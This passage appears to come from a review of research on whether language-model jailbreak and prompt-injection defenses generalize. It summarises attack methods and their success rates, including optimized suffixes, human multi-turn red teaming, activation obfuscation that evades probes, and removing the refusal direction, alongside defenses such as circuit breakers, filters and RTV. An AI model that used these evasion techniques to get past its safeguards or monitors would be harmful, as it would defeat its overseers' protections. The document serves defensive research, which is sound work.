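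Two attacks can also fit the same description but have very different success rates. Past-tense and future-tense rewrites could reasonably be listed in a dictionary as one skill, changing the tense of a request, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewrites worked far more often than their future-tense ones. A model trained on old attacks therefore won't necessarily refuse a new attack that can be described in the same terms.

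The window after the cutoff is also short, at about three months compared with 21 before it. Papers published that close together were probably in progress at the same time and drew on the same earlier work. The split is retrospective. Dabas and colleagues published in 2025, so they could have known about all the later attacks while designing the method, and those attacks could have influenced their choices even though they were kept out of the training data.

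A better test would freeze the dictionary now and score it on attacks from the next year or two. That would require working code for each new attack, which papers often don't provide. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns attack papers into runnable attacks and evaluates them under the same conditions, which should make such tests easier.

### Training on combinations of skills

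If new attacks recombine old skills, a developer can train on the combinations before attackers use them. Dabas and colleagues do this with Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which rewrites a plain harmful request to use several primitives from the dictionary at once. One example combines a request for computer code with a story that invokes authority. They train the model on many such rewrites, hoping it learns to recognize the tactics and not just particular prompts.

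ASCoT made Llama 3.1 8B's and Zephyr 7B's answers to unseen attacks less harmful than the baselines did, without sharply increasing over-refusal. The trained open model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families, with a similar rate of over-refusal, and was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4 in reasoning mode.

These results are encouraging, particularly since the open model is so small. However, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, after the attacks in the test, so the test did not measure how those two models handle later attacks. ASCoT's win on most families also doesn't show how it would do on combined ASR.

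Dabas and colleagues attribute the gains in robustness to covering more skills in training and to training on deeper combinations, meaning more skills in one prompt. Examples with only one skill did not prepare the model well enough for attacks that use several. This fits their theory, but 397 primitives form about 79,000 possible pairs, 10 million triples and 80 billion sets of five. Training can include only a tiny sample of the deeper combinations, so the model still has to generalize to the ones it hasn't seen.

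It also isn't obvious which earlier attacks a developer should learn from. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked ten kinds of attack by how often they succeeded against undefended Llama 3 8B, and again by how much examples of each helped to defend it. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.215. Optimized suffixes succeeded most often but ranked seventh as defensive examples, while role-play never succeeded but ranked second. The experiment put the examples in the model's prompt, so training on them could produce a different ranking. The result also contrasts with DAT, where training on the least effective prompts helped little.

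### One example of each new attack

A developer who can't prepare for every attack can try to respond quickly once one appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defense can protect against an attack after seeing a few examples of it. The six attack strategies included PAIR, the multi-turn attack Crescendo, long lists of examples of compliance, and requests written in cipher.

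For each attack strategy, the defender sees a successful example. Another language model then writes up to 1,000 similar prompts about other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. They tried five ways of using these prompts, and the best one fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the chat model. None of the five changed the chat model's weights, so the results don't directly measure how well refusal training generalizes.

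The study tested each defense on new requests that used the same strategies (in-distribution) and on altered versions of the strategies (out-of-distribution), such as ones with a different cipher or more examples of compliance. With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned filter reduced the average attack success rate across GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Test | Reduction in attack success | Share of the original success rate left |
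|---|---|---|
| Same strategies, new requests | 99.6% | about 1 in 250 |
| Altered strategies | 93.6% | about 1 in 16 |

Both reductions are large, but the altered attacks kept about sixteen times as large a share of their original success rate as the familiar ones. The number of generated prompts had a large effect on ASR, which averaged 12% over both tests when the filter trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% with the full set of generated prompts.

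Peng and colleagues made the altered versions themselves and knew what they would be, so the test did not split attacks by date. Real attackers could make bigger changes, especially if they know how the defense works, and Peng and colleagues leave that case to future research. They also point out that responding after an attack has succeeded works best when a single failure does little harm. Blocking the second attempt is too late if the first answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

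### Filters followed over several months

Two later studies train filters on earlier attacks and test them on later ones. Like the best method in *Rapid Response*, these filters are separate models that screen prompts, but the data in these studies includes dates.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also retrained a version every week on its own labels, with no further human labeling. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the unchanged detector.

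The dataset makes jailbreaks appear to change more slowly than they did. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. Popular old templates therefore keep reappearing in later months with new harmful requests. If a tenth of the later prompts used new templates and the detector caught all the old ones, an overall miss rate of 5.5% would mean that it missed more than half of the new ones. Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn attacks, deliberately avoided optimized ones, and assumed that attackers aren't trying to get around the detector.

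*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a true split by date. The security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work, put a filter into use on March 30, 2026. Over the following months, the researchers retrained it six times, each time adding data on one new threat that had got past it. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques, and three were kinds of harmful content that the filter had not been trained to block. The paper reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a filter misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

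| Threat, in order of arrival | Original filter | Just before training on it | After training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Disguise in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

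Training the filter on earlier threats raised its scores on later ones by only 3 to 11 points, compared with 11 to 74 points when it was trained on the threat being tested. But the filter did generalize to other attacks that used the same technique. After it was trained on mathematical disguises found in customer traffic, its score on a separately published attack of the same kind rose from 77.3 to 92.4.

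The table includes only threats that had already gotten past the filter, so these figures don't measure its average performance on new attacks. They also count both missed harmful prompts and blocked harmless ones as errors. On role-play, the original filter caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Retraining barely changed the first figure and cut the second to 1.7%, so nearly all the improvement on role-play came from blocking fewer harmless prompts.

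Extra training on earlier threats had mixed effects on later ones. After the role-play round, Ming and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that raised the scores on all five threats seen so far. The score on mathematical disguises, which the filter had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. In an earlier round, the same stage had slightly raised the score on a threat the filter had not yet seen.

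## Re-tests of published defenses by adaptive attackers and human red teams

Splitting attacks by date does not test defenses against adaptive attacks, so published defenses need separate re-tests. Independent researchers had run such re-tests on image classifiers for years and found that few defenses were as accurate as published. From 2024 on, several groups re-tested language-model defenses, some with optimization software and some with experienced human attackers.

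### R2D2 and a template chosen for it

GCG succeeded only 5.5% of the time against R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG suffixes. Two months after R2D2 was published, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported getting harmful answers from it on all 50 test requests. Like GCG, the new attack optimized a suffix, but it used a random search that needs the model's output probabilities rather than its gradients. It combined the suffix with a prompt template adapted to each model. The search could run for 10,000 steps and start over up to ten times per request, though one start was usually enough.

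The jump from 5.5% to 100% overstates what the adaptation added. Mazeika and colleagues had already reported 60.8% for TAP, and Andriushchenko and colleagues list 61% as the previous best. Even the rise from 61% to 100% is approximate, because the earlier figure comes from a different set of requests. The judging was fairly strict, since an answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10, and the researchers also read the answers themselves. They found many false positives only for Claude 2.1.

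The template may well have mattered more than the search. R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts that include an example of compliance. Mazeika and colleagues' few-shot attack had already shown this weakness, succeeding 43.5% of the time. The same general approach reached 100% success on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and about a dozen other models, but often with a different template or kind of access. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that no single method works on every model. If so, a fixed suite of attacks will make some models look safer than they are, because none of its attacks work well on them.

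### Attacks that use the weights of circuit breakers

Other researchers began re-testing circuit breakers within weeks of Zou and colleagues' paper. Zou and colleagues' own tests had included an attack on input embeddings, which succeeded on 9.6% of requests on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded on 100% of requests on both models.

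Users of a hosted model can only send text, so they can't run an embedding attack, and Schwinn and Geisler themselves call the threat model unrealistic for proprietary models. It is more realistic for these two models, whose weights anyone can download, but someone who has the weights can usually remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning and has little need for an embedding attack. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence about misuse in either case. It does show that Zou and colleagues ran a weak version of the attack, so their text attacks may have been weak too.

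In *breaking circuit breakers*, posted a few days after the circuit-breaker models were released, Thompson and Sklar (2024) of the research group Confirm Labs tested text attacks. The model was moderately vulnerable when they changed the opening of the harmful answer that GCG was set to produce. A second attack, which used the model's internal activations to choose the words of the prompt, broke it easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent.

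Their summary gave no success rate for either attack. A commenter objected that they had chosen and tested the new opening on the same request. The commenter also argued that making GCG take four times as many runs per success would be a very strong result for circuit breakers. They replied that the opening that worked was only the fourth they had tried. Both points are fair. One broken request shows that the defense can fail in this way, but not how often it fails or how much work an attacker needs.

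Thompson and Sklar also measured how often the models refused harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, the refusal rate rose from 4% for Llama 3 to 38.5% with circuit breakers. On 200 ordinary conversations, it rose only from 5.5% to 9%, close to the increase Zou and colleagues had reported. Refusing more suspicious-looking requests can easily lower an attack success rate, so some of the published improvement may come from stricter judgments about which requests are acceptable. Thompson and Sklar still considered circuit breakers a major step forward.

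In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption, shared by circuit breakers and many detectors, that harmful answers come with recognizable internal states. They trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) on Llama 3 8B to tell harmful text from harmless text. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless text, the better probes caught over 90% of the prompts from a typical jailbreak method. The probes had seen no jailbreaks in training, so they generalized very well by the standards of a static test.

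Bailey and colleagues then optimized suffixes to get a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score low. A single suffix made of 16 embedding vectors could work across many requests. In many cases the probe went from catching every attack to catching none, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. Retraining the probe on these attacks didn't help for long, because the researchers could still find new ones even after more than 70 rounds.

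Bailey and colleagues had less success with text. Suffixes made of real tokens only partly evaded the probes. They had to optimize a new suffix for each request, using the model's output probabilities and the probe's own score, and found none that worked across requests. Evading a probe also hurt performance on difficult tasks, since a model made more mistakes in database code when it hid its activations. They also studied circuit breakers and LAT in the same paper and link the failures of both to the same kind of disguised activations.

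### People at a chat window

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave their attackers much less access. Experienced commercial red teamers at Scale AI attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B by chatting with them. They could not see the weights or output probabilities, or write the start of the model's answer. Each person had 30 minutes per request, and at most three people tried the same request, without sharing notes.

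The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three defenses whose weights they had. Against circuit breakers, the automated attacks had a combined ASR of 8.3%, while the human red teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the 240 HarmBench requests. Against Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT, the automated attacks reached 10.0% and the red teamers 75.4%. Successful human attacks took about 14 minutes on average against circuit breakers and 17 against LAT.

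Automated results were also a poor guide to which defense was stronger. Cygnet had a 0.0% success rate under every text attack that Zou and colleagues tried and looked safer than circuit breakers alone. The red teamers broke it more often, on 70.4% of requests. (Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two Cygnet figures directly, because they may have used a different system prompt.)

The scoring probably understates how often the red teamers succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a second person and GPT-4o all approved it, and GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the conversations that both people had approved.

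The reason people did so much better than software is less clear. About 92% of their successful conversations took more than one turn, while the automated attacks they were compared with were limited to one. But Gong and colleagues' automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against the same circuit-breaker model only 12.9% to 23.4% of the time. Those tests used different requests and a different judge, but they suggest that extra turns explain only part of the gap. The red teamers also changed tactics to suit each model. Several noticed that the circuit-breaker model reacted to particular words, and one complained that even asking what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. These reports are consistent with the model's high refusal rate on OR-Bench.

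The 51.7% shows that people can often get past circuit breakers. Li and colleagues did not have their red teamers attack Llama 3 without a defense, so the result doesn't measure how much harder circuit breakers made the attacks.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the broadest of these re-tests in October 2025. They attacked twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

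These tests used jailbreaks against only two of the twelve defenses, circuit breakers and RPO, which adds an optimized protective instruction to the prompt. The tests of the other ten used prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in something an assistant reads, such as an email. Refusal training isn't designed to catch these, because the user's request is harmless and the hidden instruction may look harmless too.

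The attackers were of four kinds:

- **Gradient-based search.** The researchers ran GCG on RPO alone, with 96% success. They consider gradient methods for text still unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training wrote a prompt, saw the reply and a score, and tried again. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions per request, and training then favored whatever had scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
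- **Evolutionary search.** Another language model rewrote the most promising prompts from a growing pool, for up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so the 100% is probably not an artifact of the judge. The check mattered because the attacker's score included the verdict of the lenient HarmBench judge, so the attacker could have learned to produce answers that start harmfully and then become incoherent. Elsewhere, they saw an attacker raise its score just by repeating a string many times.

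They ran the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 47 |
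| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model. A developer who tested any of these defenses on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have measured a perfect score without learning whether the defense helped.

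Nasr and colleagues conclude that instructions such as Spotlighting add no robustness. This holds for Gemini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 99%. On GPT-5 Mini, however, it cut the rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 cases out of 80. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but these figures don't establish that. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

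The competition covered only prompt injections. Together, its participants beat every challenge, including all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those. Nasr and colleagues point out that this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

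Success rates per submission are no better for comparing defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of entries succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered and how much practice they had. The competition is good evidence that determined people can get past these defenses, but evidence about human jailbreaks has to come from tests like Li and colleagues'.

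### The missing case of training against live attacks

Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers and two prompt-injection defenses, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, as defenses that train on adversarial examples. They break all three and conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks does not generalize. That conclusion fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than circuit breakers, which were trained without jailbreak prompts. The failure of circuit breakers is instead evidence against the idea that they should work whatever form the prompt takes.

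They make an exception for adversarial training that optimizes the attack inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. They say it gives meaningful robustness, but only to the kind of attack used in training. None of the twelve defenses was a chat model trained this way. The closest was Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective, and the reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case. Because detecting injections is a different task from refusing requests, this is only weak evidence that a chat model trained this way would also fail.

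The twelve results therefore don't show how R2D2, LAT, CAT or MixAT would do against the same attackers, and citing the 90% figure for them would be a mistake. The 2024 re-tests partly answer the question for R2D2 and LAT, which both kept updating their training attacks as the model changed. Attackers who used a different kind of attack from those in training still succeeded 100% of the time against R2D2, by adding a template, and 75.4% of the time against LAT, through ordinary conversation.

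Those results don't settle the narrower claim that such training protects against stronger attacks of the same kind. MixAT, DAT and the self-play models are also newer than the 2024 re-tests, and their published success rates come largely from standard attacks that their designers ran. Most of the defenses above got their good results the same way.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield computes two scores from a model's activations, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt if both are high. The JBShield paper tests the defense on Llama 3 8B against an adaptive attack, a version of GCG modified to target these scores, and reports a 0% success rate for the attack.

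Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker needs to lower only one of JBShield's two scores. Their version of GCG suppresses the model's tendency to refuse and keeps the toxic score below its threshold, but leaves the jailbreak score high. After two earlier designs fell short, the third had an average success rate of 46.2% over five settings, with a maximum of 53.4%. With JBShield's mitigation component in place, the maximum was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector on 10 to 50 examples did not fix the problem.

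Derya and Sunar then used what they had learned to build a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations that goes with refusing. RTV measures how closely the activations line up with that direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then asks how unusual this set of numbers is compared with those of normal prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance

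$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers, $\mu$ is its average over normal prompts, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers usually vary together.

Suppose there are only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt with both numbers one unit above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. If one number is a unit above average and the other a unit below, the distance is about 4.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither number is unusual alone. Suffix attacks tend to produce this kind of inconsistency between layers, which a detector that uses only one layer can't detect.

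Against the attack that broke JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that an attack prompt got a higher outlier score than a normal prompt in 99% of random pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying that attack. AUROC also covers all thresholds, whereas a working detector has to use one that blocks very few normal prompts. Bailey and colleagues therefore report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

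The better test is the attack that Derya and Sunar designed against RTV with full knowledge of how it works. It succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. An attacker has to both suppress the refusal signal and keep all 15 numbers looking normal, which they argue are conflicting aims. RTV may well be an improvement, but Derya and Sunar were testing their own defense, as JBShield's designers were when they reported 0%, and all these attacks append suffixes.

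### Access, time and money

The next table lists the re-tests of jailbreak defenses. It shows the months between the first publication of each defense and that of its re-test, and the last column shows the resources each attacker used.

| Defense | Re-test | First reported ASR | Later ASR | Months | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 5.5% (GCG), 60.8% (TAP) | 100% | 2 | Output probabilities | Up to ten searches of 10,000 steps per request |
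| Circuit breakers | *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* | 9.6% and 15.7% (embeddings) | 100% | 1 | Weights and embeddings | Gradient search |
| Circuit breakers | Thompson and Sklar | 2.5% (GCG) | No rate given | 1 | Weights | Four openings tried on one request |
| Circuit breakers | Li and colleagues | 7.5% (PAIR) | 51.7% | 2 | Chat | Up to three people, 30 minutes each |
| Cygnet | Li and colleagues | 0.0% (all text attacks) | 70.4% | 2 | Chat | Same |
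| LAT | Li and colleagues | 3.3% (PAIR) | 75.4% | 1 | Chat | Same |
| DERTA (trains refusal throughout the answer) | Li and colleagues | 68.3% (six attacks, same study) | 87.9% | 1 | Chat | Same |
| Activation probes | Bailey and colleagues | 0% of attacks missed | 100% missed | Same study | Weights and embeddings | One 16-vector suffix for all requests |
| Circuit breakers | Nasr and colleagues | 7.5% (PAIR) | 100% | 16 | Text and output probabilities | 32 sessions of five tries per request |
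| JBShield | Derya and Sunar | 0% (modified GCG) | 53.4% | About 15 | Weights | 600 steps per suffix |

A defender can fairly set aside the results that need embeddings if the model runs only behind a chat service. That removes two rows. It doesn't help circuit breakers much, because red teamers with nothing but a chat window broke more than half of the requests, and the reinforcement-learning attack also sent only text. (That attack did use output probabilities, which some services withhold.)

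The dispute over whether to count the computation an attack needs is harder to settle. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left it out of their tests. They accept that a defense may rely on the computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is beyond current technology, as it is for good encryption. They don't think a defense qualifies if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in 24 hours.

That standard makes sense where a single harmful answer could do great damage and the attacker has money. Much misuse is less dangerous or less well funded, and a provider may be satisfied with discouraging people who give up after a few tries. Nasr and colleagues allow for this when they call filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A 100% attack success rate with an open-ended budget doesn't show such a provider how much effort each success takes.

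Some of these studies contain enough information for a rough estimate. Li and colleagues allowed at most 90 minutes of attack time per request. Even if every request had used all of it, a success against circuit breakers would have taken less than three hours of work on average:

$$\frac{90 \text{ minutes}}{0.517} \approx 174 \text{ minutes}$$

The real figure must be much lower, since the average success took 14 minutes. An attacker who wants one particular answer could easily spend that long. But the red teamers were trained professionals, and Li and colleagues say their method costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so the same budget would pay for many automated attempts.

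RTV looks better by this measure. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one A100 to find a GCG suffix. If that is the right baseline, 13 times the compute is about 4.3 hours, and at a 7% success rate the attacker would need about 62 GPU-hours for each request broken. This gives some protection, but 62 GPU-hours still fits within the 24-hour cluster budget that Nasr and colleagues consider too small to count as security. The estimate also covers only suffix attacks, and the red teamers who beat LAT and circuit breakers did not need suffixes.

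The prompt-injection tests give the clearest comparison with an undefended model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search took a median of 13 queries to succeed without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, it took 58 without a defense and 110 with MELON. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate how many queries the defenses add. PIGuard's increase is close to the fourfold increase that the commenter on circuit breakers would have considered very strong, but a program can send 46 queries in a few minutes.

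## Evidence from inside the models

Re-tests show that defenses fail against new attacks, but rarely show why. The reason depends partly on what jailbreaks do inside a model. If suffixes, role-play and rephrasings all turn off refusal through the same internal change, a model trained to withstand that change under one attack should resist the others too. If each attack works differently, there is little reason to expect training on one to protect against another. Researchers have tried to find out which is true by measuring and editing activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next.

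### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate direction at each layer for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

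Removing the part of the activations that lies along $r$, the same kind of edit that ReFAT trains models under, largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On 159 HarmBench requests, removing $r$ from Qwen 7B gave an ASR of 79.2%, about the same as GCG's 79.5%, although GCG optimizes a separate suffix for each request.

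In Llama 2 7B, however, removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with it. Some of the model's refusals therefore seem not to depend on this direction.

Only someone with the weights can edit activations, so Arditi and colleagues also tested how a text attack changes the activations along $r$. They found an adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and appended it to 128 harmful requests. The activations aligned strongly with $r$ when the harmful requests had no suffix or were followed by random tokens. With the adversarial suffix, they aligned with $r$ only about as much as activations for harmless requests do. The attention heads that contributed most to $r$ normally attend to the harmful wording, but they attended to the suffix instead. This plausibly explains how a suffix prevents a refusal,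 but the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, alongside others that affect the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. A defense that trains on the removal of one direction may therefore cover only some of the ways a prompt can turn refusal off.

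### Jailbreak vectors that transfer between attacks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the jailbreaks themselves. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well on a model, they averaged the change that it made to the activations:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(a(x_j) - a(x)\big)$$

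Here $x$ is a plain request from the dataset $D$, $x_j$ is the same request with jailbreak $j$ applied, and $a$ is the middle-layer activation at the last token of the instruction. Most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0.

They then subtracted each vector while the model answered prompts that had jailbroken it, using 20 prompts for each type of jailbreak. In a separate test, they added the vectors while the model answered harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. The table gives the range of ASR, in percent, across all of each model's jailbreak vectors.

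| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13.1 | 66.2 | 34.3–82.9 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–13.9 | 56.5 | 42.9–88.6 | 18.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 0–0.4 | 61.3 | 27.1–92.9 | 0.0 |
| MPT 7B | 0–10.7 | 71.4 | 41.4–68.6 | 18.6 |

The subtraction test used only prompts that had already jailbroken the model, so the starting ASR was 100%. Ball and colleagues computed a vector from GCG suffixes for three models. On all three, subtracting it blocked every jailbreak in the test, including role-play and fiction, which look nothing like a suffix. They conclude that the jailbreaks share a component that a defense could use.

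The vectors may transfer simply because all successful jailbreaks prevent refusal, however they do it. A jailbreak's vector therefore probably contains something like $-r$, so subtracting it would add refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding refusal makes a model turn down even harmless requests. The random vectors rule out general disruption as the cause, but not this explanation. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors on harmless requests would help test it, because a vector that mainly adds refusal should make the model refuse those too.

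Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. On most of the models, effective jailbreaks weakened the activations' alignment with a "harmfulness" direction. But the size of the reduction didn't track the success rate. Hiding the request among poetry exercises reduced the alignment more than most jailbreaks did, but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 14B, a role-play attack reduced it relatively little and succeeded 97% of the time.

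### Probes that fail on held-out attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) report contrary evidence in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, then trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the attack would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On new prompts from attacks seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

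Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful attacks out of their probes' training in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. These features do seem to affect the model's behavior, since shifting its activations in the direction that a nonlinear probe associated with jailbreak success nearly doubled the baseline attack success rate.

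A probe can do well on familiar attacks without learning why any of them work. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80 of 100 prompts and another on 20 of 100. Half of the 200 attempts succeed, but a probe that only identifies the attack can predict the outcome correctly 160 times. It would have no useful basis for predicting the outcome of a third attack. The drop in accuracy on new attacks may therefore reflect what the probes learned more than what the jailbreaks have in common. Kirch and colleagues accept that there could be universal features their probes don't detect.

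Some of the probes also had very few successful jailbreaks to learn from. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded on about 42 of 300 requests (14%), and the median attack on about 6. Transfer was poor except on Ministral 8B, where the median attack success rate was 26% and the highest was over 90%. Kirch and colleagues point out that this model had no explicit safety fine-tuning, but its probes also had far more successful jailbreaks to learn from.

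The results are compatible if jailbreaks work in different ways at first but eventually have the same effect on the model. Ball and colleagues measured the shift that jailbreaks produce, while Kirch and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would produce it. A suffix might draw attention away from the harmful words and a story might make them look acceptable, but both would leave refusal turned off. Training on suffixes could then teach a model to handle suffixes without helping it with stories. This fits the results for R2D2 and PAP-AT, each of which remained vulnerable to the attack used to train the other. A shared effect would also give methods that perturb activations, such as LAT, a better chance of covering several attacks at once, although Li and colleagues' red teamers still broke a LAT model most of the time.

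### Harm that the model represents but does not refuse

When a jailbreak works, the model may still represent the request as harmful. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness, measured at the instruction, and for refusal, measured just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, where it could be mixed with refusal, and this may explain part of their result. When they averaged over the whole instruction instead, the reductions in harmfulness were smaller on three of their four models.

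In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in three models that read images. They kept the harmful request in plain text and added an image, which can be enough to make such a model comply. In the middle and later layers, a linear classifier could separate harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs almost perfectly. The models were therefore not simply representing jailbroken inputs as harmless, and many of the harmful answers included safety warnings.

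They also computed a single direction from refused to jailbroken inputs on one dataset. On a second dataset and under four purpose-built attacks, jailbroken inputs had moved farther along this direction than refused inputs had. This is good evidence that different image attacks lead to a common end state. It may not apply to rephrasings, which can change how harmful the text itself looks.

The signal can also persist after a harmful answer has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers were easier to tell apart at these tokens than at the last generated token, and the distinction became clearer as the answer went on. So a defense may be able to use a signal the model already has instead of training the model to recognize each new attack.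 But attackers can target such signals too, as Bailey and colleagues showed with obfuscated activations.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

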